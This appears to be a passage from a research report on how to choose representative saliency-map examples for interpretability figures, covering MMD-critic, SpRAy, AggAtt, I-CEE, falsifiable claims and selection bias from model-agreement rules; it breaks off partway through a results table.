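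The middle term rewards prototypes that resemble many images in the dataset, and the last term penalises prototypes that resemble one another. Szabó (2017), in *Criticism for Interpretability*, states the objective as finding a set of limited size that minimises this quantity. A greedy algorithm again adds one image at a time.

The witness function then shows where the match fails. At any image $x$ it is the average similarity to the dataset minus the average similarity to the prototypes:

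$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i k(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_j k(x,z_j).$$

A large positive value means that the prototypes include too few images like $x$ relative to the dataset, and a large negative value means that they include too many. Criticisms are the images with the largest values in either direction. DEEL's *MMDCritic*, a software version of the method, adds a regularisation term to the score to keep the criticisms from all being alike.

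Suppose a dataset has ten photographs of dogs, four on grass, four indoors and two in snow. Let the similarity be 1 for two photographs with the same setting and 0 otherwise. With a budget of two prototypes, one from grass and one from indoors give

$$0.36 - 0.80 + 0.50 = 0.06.$$

Replacing the indoor photograph with a snowy one raises this to 0.26, and using two grass photographs raises it to 0.56. The algorithm therefore chooses no snowy photograph as a prototype. The witness function is $0.4-0.5=-0.1$ for grass and for indoors, but $0.2-0=0.2$ for snow, so a snowy photograph becomes the first criticism. A figure showing only prototypes would have omitted snow, the setting a reader might most want to check.

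Kim and colleagues report that a pilot study with human subjects found the selected images useful for understanding and reasoning about data. They also tested the prototypes without people, by giving each new image the label of its nearest prototype, and this classifier was competitive with other methods. The second test is good evidence that the prototypes represent the data, but it doesn't show whether they represent a network's saliency maps. Two nearly identical photographs of horses may produce very different maps if only one has a watermark. To choose representative maps, a researcher would have to measure the similarity between maps instead of photographs.

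### Clusters of heatmaps

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares heatmaps using spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. This method sorts the heatmaps into groups so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it, and researchers use the name for models that get right answers from irrelevant clues.

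The program first computes a heatmap for every image of a class using layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the class score back through the model. Each unit divides its share of the score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit holds 8 points and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The program then shrinks all the maps to the same small size and shape, which speeds up the comparison.

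The next step is spectral clustering. The program links each map to the maps most like it, then uses the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links to find groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. If the maps fell into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. In real data the groups overlap a little, so the program looks for a jump in the size of the eigenvalues. Four small eigenvalues followed by a much larger one suggest four distinct groups. In this method, a representative image is a member of a group of images whose maps look alike.

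Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images in 20 classes. The model was an older kind of classifier built on Fisher vectors, which summarise the small patches in an image. SpRAy found four groups. In one, the maps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another, wooden hurdles and other signs of horse riding. In the remaining two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, the maps highlighted a source tag, a small credit printed in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs.

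The researchers confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the prediction "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained on the same data gave nearly the same output with and without the tag.

The tag example gives only limited support for choosing images by algorithm, because SpRAy recovered a shortcut that Lapuschkin and colleagues had already noticed in individual heatmaps. A random sample of twelve horse photographs would probably have revealed it too, since there is only about a 7 percent chance that none of them would have the tag.

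The other discovery made with SpRAy is more persuasive. The neural network accepts only square images, so the researchers had filled in the borders of the others. The clusters for "aeroplane" showed that the network partly recognised aeroplanes from this filling, which was usually plain blue because the photographs had sky at the edges. Filling the borders differently strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. People tend to look at the object, and a faint pattern at the edge of a map is easy to dismiss until a program puts many such maps side by side.

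One limit of clustering is that it compares where the maps are bright rather than what the photographs show there, which is probably why one shortcut produced two groups of horse photographs. For the same reason, it might split photographs with the same watermark into many groups if the watermark appears in a different place in each. Shrinking the maps can also erase small details, and a person still has to look at each group and decide what its maps have in common. The method remains in use despite these limits. A 2026 review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, describes it as a way to find shortcuts and pairs it with a later technique, Class Artifact Compensation, that tries to remove them from a trained model.

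### From the best maps to the worst

Rao and colleagues designed AggAtt to show how an attribution method performs over a whole dataset, including its best and worst results. It uses the two-by-two grids of the grid pointing game, which are built from photographs that the network classifies with at least 0.99 confidence. The researcher picks one position, such as the top left, and computes an attribution map for each grid, using the class of the photograph in that position.

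The program sorts the maps from the highest localisation score to the lowest and divides them into six bins, at 0–2, 2–5, 5–50, 50–95, 95–98 and 98–100 percent of the ranking. Rao and colleagues made the outer bins small because the methods behaved consistently over most inputs and differed sharply at the extremes. The program then averages the maps in each bin, pixel by pixel, to give six summary pictures. For individual examples, the researchers show the median-ranked map from the first bin and from the last. Each example therefore represents a stated part of the ranking, and the researcher cannot pick a flattering one.

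The worst bins showed that every method did poorly on some grids. In many of these cases, Grad-CAM and another gradient method highlighted a different photograph that shared features with the target class, as with the two dogs described earlier. These maps may therefore have been accurate.

Rao and colleagues could identify errors in the maps with DiFull, in which the other photographs in the grid cannot affect the score. They put photographs of the same class at the top left and bottom right, and computed maps for the one at the top left. Grad-CAM highlighted both, so its highlighting of the bottom-right photograph was certainly an error. This happens because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight for the whole grid, so features of that class light up wherever they occur. RISE, a method that covers random parts of the picture, located the right photograph in about half of the cases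 and gave noisy maps in the rest. A few hand-picked examples could have made RISE look either excellent or useless.

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), Rao and colleagues extended their evaluations to deeper networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152, and reported that the main trends held.

AggAtt works only because the target photograph is always in the same place. In ordinary photographs the object may be anywhere, so averaging the maps would produce a blur in the middle. An average can mislead even on grids. If half the maps in a bin highlight only the left side of the target and half only the right, their average covers the whole target, although no single map does. The confidence filter also limits the bins to photographs the network classifies correctly and with confidence, so even the worst bin doesn't show what maps look like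 when the network is wrong.

Much of this approach also works without the grids. If each object has a bounding box, a researcher can score the saliency maps of ordinary photographs, sort them by score, and print the images at, say, the 1st, 25th, 50th, 75th and 99th percentiles. This needs no averaging and can include misclassified images, though the score then counts any highlighted background as an error. When comparing two methods, the median example may be a different photograph for each, so the researcher must choose between showing each method at its own median and showing both on the same image.

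### Examples chosen for the viewer

All these methods would give every reader the same images. Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023) argue in *I-CEE* that the best examples depend on what the viewer already knows. For example, someone who tells birds apart by colour needs to see cases where the model relies on shape.

I-CEE first extracts a set of concepts from the network's internal activity. It then asks the user to label some images, and estimates from the answers how well the user can apply each concept. This gives a simulated user $g$, who assigns a probability to each label. For an image $x$ with saliency map $e$, to which the network gives the label $y$, the program computes

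$$g(y \mid x) - g(y \mid x, e),$$

the fall in the simulated user's confidence in the network's label once the map is added. It shows the images with the largest values. The reasoning comes from research on learning, which found that people correct an error more readily when they had been confident in it.

The human study had 100 participants and two sets of images, birds and traffic signs. Participants first studied two classes, although the images came from four, to give them the same initial gap in knowledge as a predefined simulated user. Half then saw 20 explanations chosen by I-CEE, and half saw 20 chosen by Bayesian Teaching, an earlier method that treats all users alike. Finally, everyone predicted the network's label for 15 new images.

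On traffic signs, accuracy was 11.5 percent higher with I-CEE (p = 0.007). On birds, accuracy did not differ significantly overall. For the six bird images that the network misclassified, participants predicted its answer 46.3 percent of the time with I-CEE and 40.3 percent with the earlier method. Rong and colleagues treat this as a sign that their examples help people foresee the network's mistakes, but six images is a small sample, and most predictions were wrong in both groups.

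The study shows that the choice of examples can change what people learn about a model. It does not show that an algorithm works better than random selection, because the simulations included random sampling but no participants saw random images. It also did not test personal tailoring, since everyone in the I-CEE group saw examples chosen for the same simulated user. A printed figure has many readers with different gaps in their knowledge, so the method suits an interactive tool better than a paper.

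### Examples that make a feature plain

There is also a philosophical argument against looking for typical images at all. Catherine Elgin, a philosopher who has written about how examples produce understanding, holds that an example must both have a feature and draw attention to it. A paint company's sample card is a good example of a colour because it has almost no other features to distract a customer. A painted wall in a house is a more typical use of the paint but a worse example of the colour.

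Bird guides follow the same principle. A photograph of a robin shows one bird in one pose, perhaps in poor light and half hidden by leaves. The drawing in a guide emphasises the red breast and leaves out whatever does not help identify the species. For this reason, Roger Tory Peterson, whose guides popularised this style, thought a good drawing taught more than a photograph.

On this view, a prototype is often a poor example. It has the ordinary clutter of a photograph, and a reader who sees ten typical horses will naturally think the model recognises horses by their shape, even if it relies on the source tag. A saliency map helps by marking the tag, but it marks a region rather than a feature, so a bright patch on a robin's breast could mean the model uses the colour, the texture or the outline.

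The Ferrari with a source tag is a better example than any of these. It separates the tag from everything else associated with horses, so anyone who sees the prediction change can immediately tell what the classifier responds to. The image is useful even though it is not statistically representative, since the dataset contains no such photograph.

The argument is convincing as an account of teaching, but it has two limits. A researcher must already know which feature matters to make it plain, and the Ferrari came only after the heatmaps had drawn attention to the tag. An example also doesn't show how widely it applies. The Ferrari would look the same whether the tag appeared in a fifth of horse photographs or in only one. The researcher has to state this in the text, because without it even a clear example can mislead readers.

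### Coverage and frequency

Algorithms that select for variety share this second limit. Suppose a network's maps highlight wheels in 950 of 1,000 images and a watermark in the other 50. An algorithm designed to cover both features with two images will correctly show one of each. A reader who mistakes those images for a random sample will conclude that the network relies on the watermark half the time, when the maps highlight it in only 5 percent of images.

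The remedy is to print the missing numbers, which differ from method to method.

| Method | What a displayed image stands for | What a reader needs to judge frequency |
|---|---|---|
| SP-LIME | Features that the other chosen images do not cover | The share of images that use each feature |
| Prototypes and criticisms | A part of the dataset that the prototypes match well or badly | A weight for each image |
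| SpRAy | A group of similar maps | The size of each group |
| AggAtt | A stretch of the ranking | Nothing more, as each bin is a stated percentage |
| I-CEE | Something the viewer is likely to misunderstand | A separate random sample |

*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, 2017) builds on the work of Kim and colleagues and gives each prototype a weight that indicates its importance. The lowest-weighted prototypes serve as criticisms. The best solution for clusters is to treat them as the groups in a stratified sample and print the size of each, so that readers see the rare patterns and know that they are rare.

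### Dependence on the maps and the settings

An algorithm that selects images by their saliency maps also inherits the maps' faults. If an attribution method fails to highlight a watermark that the network uses, the algorithm can't select images for showing that the network relies on it. If the method produces strange maps for some images, the algorithm may present them as an unusual strategy of the network. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* makes the related point that the selection algorithm needs its own validation even when the explanation method is sound.

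The problem is worse when a figure compares two networks. If a researcher chooses images to cover the features in network A's maps, the figure will show the full variety of A's maps but not necessarily of network B's, so B may look more uniform than it is. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this in their human test by having the algorithm alternate between the two classifiers. An algorithm such as MMD-critic can instead select images from the photographs alone, so that neither network's maps influence the choice, but it may then miss differences that appear only in the maps.

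Finally, researchers can still influence which images an algorithm selects. Just as they can redraw a random sample, they can rerun the algorithm with a new kernel, number of clusters, map size or threshold until the figure looks right. Each version would be reproducible and have a respectable description. Hinns and colleagues found the same weakness in counterfactual explanations. Fixing the settings before computing the maps prevents this tuning. If that is impossible, researchers can report how many of the displayed images change under other reasonable settings.

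## The case for treating example images as hypotheses, not evidence

Some researchers argue that no selection rule can turn example images into good evidence about how a model works. They say a few heatmaps can suggest what a classifier relies on, but researchers then have to state that hypothesis precisely and test it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, object that researchers often assume, without checking, that an explanation method reflects something real about the model and that the displayed examples are typical. Better selection helps only with the second assumption. Even a random sample of heatmaps is uninformative if the method produces convincing maps regardless of what the network has learned.

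A saliency map can look sensible without reflecting what the network has learned. Leavitt and Morcos cite tests by Adebayo and colleagues, who reset networks' learned weights to random values and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly identical maps. Many of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a photograph without using a classifier. People notice outlines too, so such maps look sensible to them.

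Leavitt and Morcos also worry that vivid graphics can produce a strong feeling of understanding whether or not they are accurate. They advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a picture feels.

They also complain that researchers rarely state claims in a form that could fail. For example, no map would count against the claim that a network "focuses on relevant regions". If a map covers the whole object, the claim seems right. If it covers only the head, researchers can say that the head is the distinctive part, and if it covers the background, they can say that the network is using context.

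Finally, inspecting every map takes too long. Three networks and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images give 150,000 maps, which would take over 200 hours to view at five seconds each. Researchers therefore look at a few, and may pick flattering ones without meaning to. This objection is weaker than the others, because about 80 random maps are enough for a rough estimate of how common a pattern is. But if researchers fix a criterion beforehand and count how many random maps meet it, they are already taking a measurement, which is what Leavitt and Morcos want.

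### Writing a claim that could fail

Leavitt and Morcos use the example of neurons that respond mainly to one feature, such as curves, to show how to strengthen a hypothesis in stages. The table adapts their stages to a classifier of diseased leaves.

| Strength | Their claim about neurons | A similar claim about leaves | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of the network | The classifier focuses on disease | No result could contradict it |
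| Weak | If selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist | If lesions matter, some maps should highlight them | Some maps might do so by chance |
| Average | Switching off selective neurons should lower accuracy | Covering lesions should lower accuracy | Covering any part of the leaf might do the same |
| Strong | The fall should match each neuron's selectivity, unless combinations of neurons matter more | Covering lesions should do more damage than covering equal areas of healthy leaf, unless the background matters more | The result may not hold for other data |

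A figure of selected heatmaps can support only the weak version, but it is still useful for deciding which strong version to test. Leavitt and Morcos explicitly want researchers to keep using intuition this way.

### Testing claims about game-playing agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested claims of this kind about agents, programs that learn to play Atari video games by trial and error. Researchers often explain an agent's behaviour with saliency maps of the game screen. Atrey and colleagues found 46 such claims in 11 of a set of 90 papers. In all 46, researchers treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. For one of these, researchers suspected that an agent had memorised its routes in Ms. Pac-Man, so they added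 a pellet beside a familiar path, and the agent ignored it.

Some of the other claims are hard to test. One is that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Another is that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when it is close to its target.

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. A researcher can then change the scene and check whether the map changes as the claim predicts. They did this with ToyBox, a version of the games that lets researchers set the position of each object. Many saliency methods blur or cover pixels, which creates screens the game would never show, and a network's response to such screens may mean little. ToyBox instead changes the game's state and then draws the screen normally.

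Atrey and colleagues tested three claims, using three kinds of saliency map. The best known concerns Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to remove bricks from a wall. Maps often highlight a gap, or tunnel, in the wall, and people have concluded that agents learn to aim the ball through it. If so, the tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. But it became less salient when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left, and more salient when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. The tunnel's salience therefore depended at least partly on its location.

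The next claim concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's figure. Perhaps the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent did worse in every case, so it did depend on the score in some way. But its performance fell by different amounts, while the score stayed about as bright on the maps as before. In maps made by masking whole objects, changes in brightness correlated only weakly with changes in performance (0.04 to 0.27). The maps correctly identified the score as something that affected the agent's play, but they didn't show how the agent used it.

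The last claim came from watching Amidar, where enemies seemed to become brighter in the saliency maps as they approached the player. Atrey and colleagues recorded distance and brightness over 1,000 frames, then moved the enemies to test whether distance affected brightness. They conclude that there was no substantial relationship, but in maps made by blurring parts of the screen, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations weakened to between −0.13 and 0.13, with no consistent direction. The observers had seen a weak pattern, but distance probably didn't cause it.

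Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can help explore an agent's behaviour but cannot explain it without other evidence. Their tests cover one type of agent and two games. They picked claims about behaviour that was unusual, interesting or popular, so the results cannot show how many of the 46 published claims are wrong. When a prediction fails, the map may be wrong rather than the claim, since an agent could aim at tunnels even if the saliency method did not show it. Either way, the original map was not enough to establish the claim.

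Writing about language models, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that observation can show that two things occur together, but showing that one affects the other requires changing the first. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested an image classifier this way by pasting a source tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari.

### Three patients and a full test set

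A study of chest X-rays shows how much the impression given by a few example maps can differ from a measurement. Qiu, Rivaz and Xiao (2023), in *Is visual explanation with Grad-CAM more reliable for deeper neural networks?*, trained nine networks to detect pneumothorax, in which air collects around a lung and can make it collapse. They displayed Grad-CAM maps for three patients, then scored the maps over the test set of 1,000 scans.

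For each map, they subtracted the average heat outside the hand-outlined affected region from the average heat inside it. Each map runs from 0 to 1, so a perfect map would score 1 and an evenly spread map would score 0. A negative score means the map was hotter outside the region than inside.

| Network | Maps of the three displayed patients | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | On the region in at least two, with a second hot area | 0.186 | −0.213 |
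| VGG19 | On the region in two, off it in the third, with a second hot area | 0.166 | −0.365 |
| ResNet18 | On the region, slightly off-centre | 0.162 | −0.366 |
| ResNet34 | On the region | 0.133 | −0.452 |
| ResNet50 | On the region | 0.142 | −0.287 |
| ResNet101 | Split between two areas | 0.183 | −0.320 |
| ViT small | Scattered | 0.052 | −0.251 |
| ViT base | More scattered | 0.081 | −0.233 |
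| ViT large | Most scattered | 0.051 | −0.319 |

The vision transformers' maps are the least precise in both the pictures and the scores, but the two give different rankings for the convolutional networks. A reader of the figure would probably put ResNet34 and ResNet50 first and rank ResNet101 lower because its maps are split. By mean score, ResNet101 is almost level with VGG16 at the top, and ResNet34 is the lowest of the six, significantly below ResNet101.

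This could be a quirk of the score, since most of an X-ray lies outside the affected region and a small stray hot area barely raises the average there. But ResNet101 came first when Qiu and colleagues measured what share of the hottest area fell inside the region, which penalises stray areas more directly.

The figure also makes larger transformers' maps look worse, although mean scores do not differ significantly between sizes, and scores on the other measure improve slightly with size.

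Readers also couldn't anticipate the failures from the figure. All 27 maps in it at least indicate the correct side of the chest, but every network had a negative score on at least one test scan. ResNet101's scores have a standard deviation of 0.265, so if they followed a bell curve, about a quarter would be negative. A random sample of three patients would then include no negative scores 43 percent of the time.

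Three patients are also too few to rank the networks. The average of ResNet101's scores on three randomly chosen patients would typically be off by about 0.15 ($0.265/\sqrt{3}$), which is three times the difference between its mean and ResNet34's. Showing the same patients for every network reduces this problem only if the networks tend to do well and badly on the same scans.

Qiu and colleagues had the scores, but they still write that ResNet18, 34 and 50 "consistently highlighted relevant regions". That description fits the three pictures better than the measurements, and is a small example of how pictures can sway researchers, as Leavitt and Morcos describe.

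The scores have limits too. They cannot cover the half of the test set without the disease, because healthy scans have no affected region to outline. They also measure whether a map agrees with a human outline, but a network might use something else to classify a scan.

### What measurements can miss

Averages can hide rare failures. Readers can't tell from a mean of 0.183 that some maps point away from the disease, and even the lowest score does not show what went wrong on that scan. Olah and Jermyn make this argument in Anthropic's *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), an essay about studying the insides of AI models. They use Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look very different when plotted. They also describe how their own team mistakenly thought a new training technique was promising, based on summary numbers,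 until they looked at the features it produced. The best answer is to publish the whole distribution of scores and then look at the worst cases.

Researchers also cannot measure a pattern that nobody has noticed. Before Lapuschkin and colleagues examined clusters of heatmaps, nobody would have thought to score how much a network relied on the padding at the borders of aeroplane photographs. Olah and Jermyn compare young fields to nineteenth-century physics, when no list of explanations for the Sun's energy would have included nuclear reactions. Leavitt and Morcos could accept this, as could Atrey and colleagues, since they too want pictures to supply hypotheses.

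Olah and Jermyn go further and argue that some pictures are evidence by themselves. When Robert Hooke drew cells under a microscope, the structure was too detailed to be noise or a fault in the lens. His drawing would have been convincing even if he had left out hundreds of dull specimens. But they say that certain saliency maps, whose striking structure mostly comes from the photograph underneath, need "some other principled argument or experiment". So one of the strongest defences of pictures as evidence does not extend to many heatmap figures.

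Another reply is that quantitative tests also select images. The grid pointing game often uses only confidently classified photographs, and the pneumothorax scores leave out healthy patients. This is correct, and an average over only correctly classified images has the same selection bias as a figure showing a few of them. But the average removes most of the error that comes from having only a few examples, and it leaves no freedom to choose among the images that passed the filter.

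A metric can also measure the wrong thing. Moshkovitz and colleagues list "visualization as validation" as a fault in their checklist for explanation papers, and they are almost as critical of mathematically precise metrics with no proven practical use. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, only 35.3 percent had used quantitative metrics to evaluate their explanations, and 44.1 percent said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

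Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider the argument that exploratory work should come first because deep learning advanced by trial and error, ahead of theory. They reply that in deep learning, anyone could see whether predictions improved. Explanation research has no such clear signal of progress, so more trial and error may only add to the confusion.

### Holding explanations to the standards of a test

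*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running an explanation method on a network with random weights as well as on the trained one, a control that would suit many heatmap studies. If the random network's heatmaps fall on the object almost as often, the trained network's heatmaps are poor evidence that it learned to use the object. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis of the time reported brain activity related to the people's emotions.

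Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) set a higher standard in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They argue that explanations could become part of how researchers evaluate models, because two models with the same accuracy may reach their answers in very different ways. For this, an explanation has to be falsifiable (some test could prove it wrong), reproducible (it holds up across repeated runs and small changes) and predictive (it correctly forecasts what the model will do on new inputs).

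The main example is a translation program whose training data contains no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that makes the program choose masculine words might respond to doctors or to men. Every training example fits both readings, so more of them cannot show which is right, but a sentence about a man with another job could.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods and find that none clearly meets all three standards. Attention, which researchers often display as heatmaps, meets none. The ratings do not cover Grad-CAM, but the standards apply easily to its maps. Suppose the heatmap for a photograph of a snow shovel highlights the snow. A researcher who thinks the network relies on snow should predict that it will label snowy photographs without a shovel as "shovel" more often than similar photographs without snow. The researcher should then test that prediction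 on new photographs of both kinds.

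## Does choosing by model agreement change what the heatmaps show?

Choosing images by whether the models agree can distort a figure only if the rule excludes many images and the excluded images have different saliency maps from the ones shown. Researchers have measured fairly well how many images are excluded, but only partly how much their saliency maps differ.

### How large the groups are

In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained 13 networks on ImageNet. Most were versions of ResNet-18 that differed in one respect, such as the order of the training images or the random starting weights, and a few had a different architecture. Validation accuracy ranged from 65.87 to 71.47 percent. Of the images, 48.2 percent were classified correctly by all 13 networks, 14.3 percent by none, and the remaining 37.5 percent by some but not all.

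These groups are far larger than chance would produce. If 13 networks were each right 69 percent of the time, independently of one another and of the image, the all-correct share would be

$$0.69^{13} \approx 0.008,$$

or about 400 of the 50,000 validation images instead of 24,100. The all-wrong group would almost certainly be empty. At the other extreme, if the networks all failed on exactly the same images, 69 percent would be all-correct, 31 percent all-wrong and none mixed. The real networks are much closer to this second case.

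Meding and colleagues then repeated the count with 11 very different models, including a vision transformer, a heavily compressed network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. The shares were similar, with 46.0 percent of images in the all-correct group, 11.5 percent in the all-wrong group and 42.5 percent in between. But a figure caption defines the first two groups as images that all models get right or all get wrong, while the main text says "all except one model". If the count allows one exception, the strict all-correct and all-wrong groups are smaller than these figures, and more than 42.5 percent of the images are mixed. The appendix lists 21,248 images in the middle group, which matches the 42.5 percent but doesn't show which definition was used.

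All of these models date from 2021 or earlier. Better models should enlarge the all-correct group and shrink the all-wrong one, though a single weak model is enough to keep the all-correct group small. Newer studies confirm that models share their failures, but they count shared failures differently. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used the failures of one set of classifiers to select hard images from ImageNet-V2, a later test set built to resemble the original. On those images, 36 other classifiers that had played no part in the selection were right 23 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent on the whole test set. In medicine, *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 skin images that every tested model misclassified. If the same number of errors had fallen on images at random, every model would have misclassified between zero and three of the same images.

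A figure that shows only all-correct and all-wrong images leaves out around two-fifths of ImageNet, and one that shows only all-correct images leaves out about half.

### What kinds of images the rule selects

The two groups of images also look different to people. Meding and colleagues showed nine observers 149 pairs of photographs, each with one all-correct and one all-wrong image, and asked which would be easier for a network to classify. The observers were right 81.4 percent of the time on average, and the least accurate was right 72 percent of the time.

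In a second experiment, eight observers described 100 images from each group. The more kinds of object an image contained, the fewer networks tended to classify it correctly (a correlation of −0.37). The networks' average accuracy was 64 percent on images with a clear main category and 37 percent on those without one. It was 61 percent when the objects had a normal orientation, size and viewpoint, and 34 percent when the presentation was very odd. These figures exclude images with known label errors.

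The groups also differ in subject matter. About 60 percent of bird photographs are all-correct and fewer than 5 percent are all-wrong. For photographs of tools, containers and miscellaneous objects, about 20 percent are all-correct and about 10 percent are all-wrong. A researcher who uses only all-correct images is therefore about three times as likely to select a given bird photograph as a given photograph of a tool or container.

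These results support the objection that all-correct images are the easy ones. All-correct images tend to show one kind of object in a normal pose, and a saliency map is also most likely to fall on the object in images like these. Bad labels alone don't explain the mixed images, since human raters disagreed about 9 percent of them, close to the 8.8 percent for the whole validation set.

An all-correct rule may also favour images that the models represent in similar ways. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) compared three image models, CLIP, DINOv2 and ViT-21K, each with a simple classifier trained on its output. For each test image, it listed the 50 training images that each model treated as most similar, and measured how much CLIP's list overlapped with the other two. All three classifiers were right on 24.1 percent of images with an average overlap below 10 percent, and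 on 68.3 percent of images with an average overlap of at least 40 percent. This is a reason to suspect that all-correct images make models look more alike than they are, although overlap between these lists does not show that the models' heatmaps would also match.

Meding and colleagues measured how similarly their networks behaved with error consistency, a number that compares how often two networks are both right or both wrong with how often chance would make them so:

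$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which the two networks are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two networks that are each right 69 percent of the time would match on 57 percent of images by chance. On the full validation set, $\kappa$ was around 0.7, so such a pair would match on about 87 percent of images.

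When Meding and colleagues removed the all-correct and all-wrong images, error consistency fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero. They conclude that these easy and impossible images had obscured real differences between the networks. Part of the fall comes from the procedure itself, because all the networks matched on every removed image. With only two networks, the remaining images would be exactly those that one classifies correctly and the other doesn't. With 11 or 13, as Meding and colleagues point out, any two can still match on an image that only some of the networks classify correctly. The finding matters for heatmap figures because a researcher who shows only all-correct and all-wrong images keeps those on which the networks behave alike and discards the rest.

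### How far a figure can mislead

The bias depends on how the maps differ between the groups. Let $w_{\text{correct}}$, $w_{\text{mixed}}$ and $w_{\text{wrong}}$ be the shares of the test set that are all-correct, mixed and all-wrong, which add up to 1. For one model, let $m_{\text{correct}}$, $m_{\text{mixed}}$ and $m_{\text{wrong}}$ be the average of some measurement of its maps in each group, such as the share of maps that fall on the object. The average over the whole test set is

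$$M = w_{\text{correct}}m_{\text{correct}} + w_{\text{mixed}}m_{\text{mixed}} + w_{\text{wrong}}m_{\text{wrong}}.$$

A figure drawn at random from all-correct images estimates $m_{\text{correct}}$ instead. Because the three shares add up to 1, $m_{\text{correct}}$ equals $(w_{\text{correct}}+w_{\text{mixed}}+w_{\text{wrong}})\,m_{\text{correct}}$, and subtracting $M$ gives the bias:

$$m_{\text{correct}} - M = w_{\text{mixed}}(m_{\text{correct}}-m_{\text{mixed}}) + w_{\text{wrong}}(m_{\text{correct}}-m_{\text{wrong}}).$$

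With a single model there are no mixed images, so this becomes the selection-bias formula from the start of the report. The bias is negative if the maps fall on the object less often when every model is right.

The table applies this to two models. The group shares come from the 13 networks, but the rates at which each model's maps fall on the object are invented.

| Group | Share of test set | Model A | Model B | Difference |
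|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-correct | 48.2% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Mixed | 37.5% | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| All-wrong | 14.3% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Whole test set | 100% | 73.9% | 66.4% | 7.5 points |

A figure drawn only from all-correct images would overstate A's rate by 16.1 points and B's by 23.6. Adding all-wrong images would show that both models' maps often miss the object when the models misclassify an image, but the two models would still look identical. The entire 7.5-point difference between them comes from the mixed images ($0.375 \times 20$), which neither kind of figure includes, so adding more images from the same groups would not reveal it.

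Whether this is an error depends on what the researcher claims. Suppose that both models' maps fall on the object in 90 percent of the images they classify correctly and 30 percent of those they get wrong. If A is right on two-thirds of the mixed images and B on one-third, A's maps fall on the object in 70 percent of the mixed images and B's in 50 percent, as in the table. The models then differ only in accuracy. The all-correct figure correctly suggests that their maps are alike when they are right, which is what a matched comparison is meant to test.

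But the same table could arise differently. Suppose each model is right on half of the mixed images. A's maps fall on the object in 90 percent of the mixed images it gets right and 50 percent of those it gets wrong, while B's do so in 70 and 30 percent. The overall rates are again 70 and 50 percent, but now B relies less on the object than A does even in the mixed images it gets right, and an all-correct figure does not show this. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to separate the mixed images each model gets right from those it gets wrong.

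A figure can even make the worse model look better. For example, A's rate might be 90 percent and B's 80 percent on all-correct images, but A's 50 percent and B's 70 percent on mixed ones, with no difference on all-wrong images. A would then look 10 points better in a figure that used only all-correct images, but B would be 2.7 points better over the whole test set.

### A test with twelve networks

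Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) ran the closest direct test of the rule in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* They used 12 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. These were five pairs, each with an ordinary and an adversarially trained network of the same architecture, plus two ResNet-50s trained on a mixture of real and altered images. They computed maps with nine attribution methods and scored them in four ways, once on 2,000 random validation images and again on 2,000 images that both networks of a pair classify correctly, chosen separately for each architecture.

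Before sampling either set, they removed photographs that had more than one marked object or an object whose bounding box filled more than half of the image. Very large objects therefore cannot explain any difference between the sets.

Two of the four scores measure localisation. In the pointing game, a map succeeds if its brightest point lies inside the box around the object. For the stricter box-overlap score, a program draws a box around the bright part of the map, and the map succeeds if this box and the true one share more than half of the area they cover together. The table gives the average percentage of successes over the five pairs.

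| Attribution method | Pointing game, both correct | Pointing game, random | Box overlap, both correct | Box overlap, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
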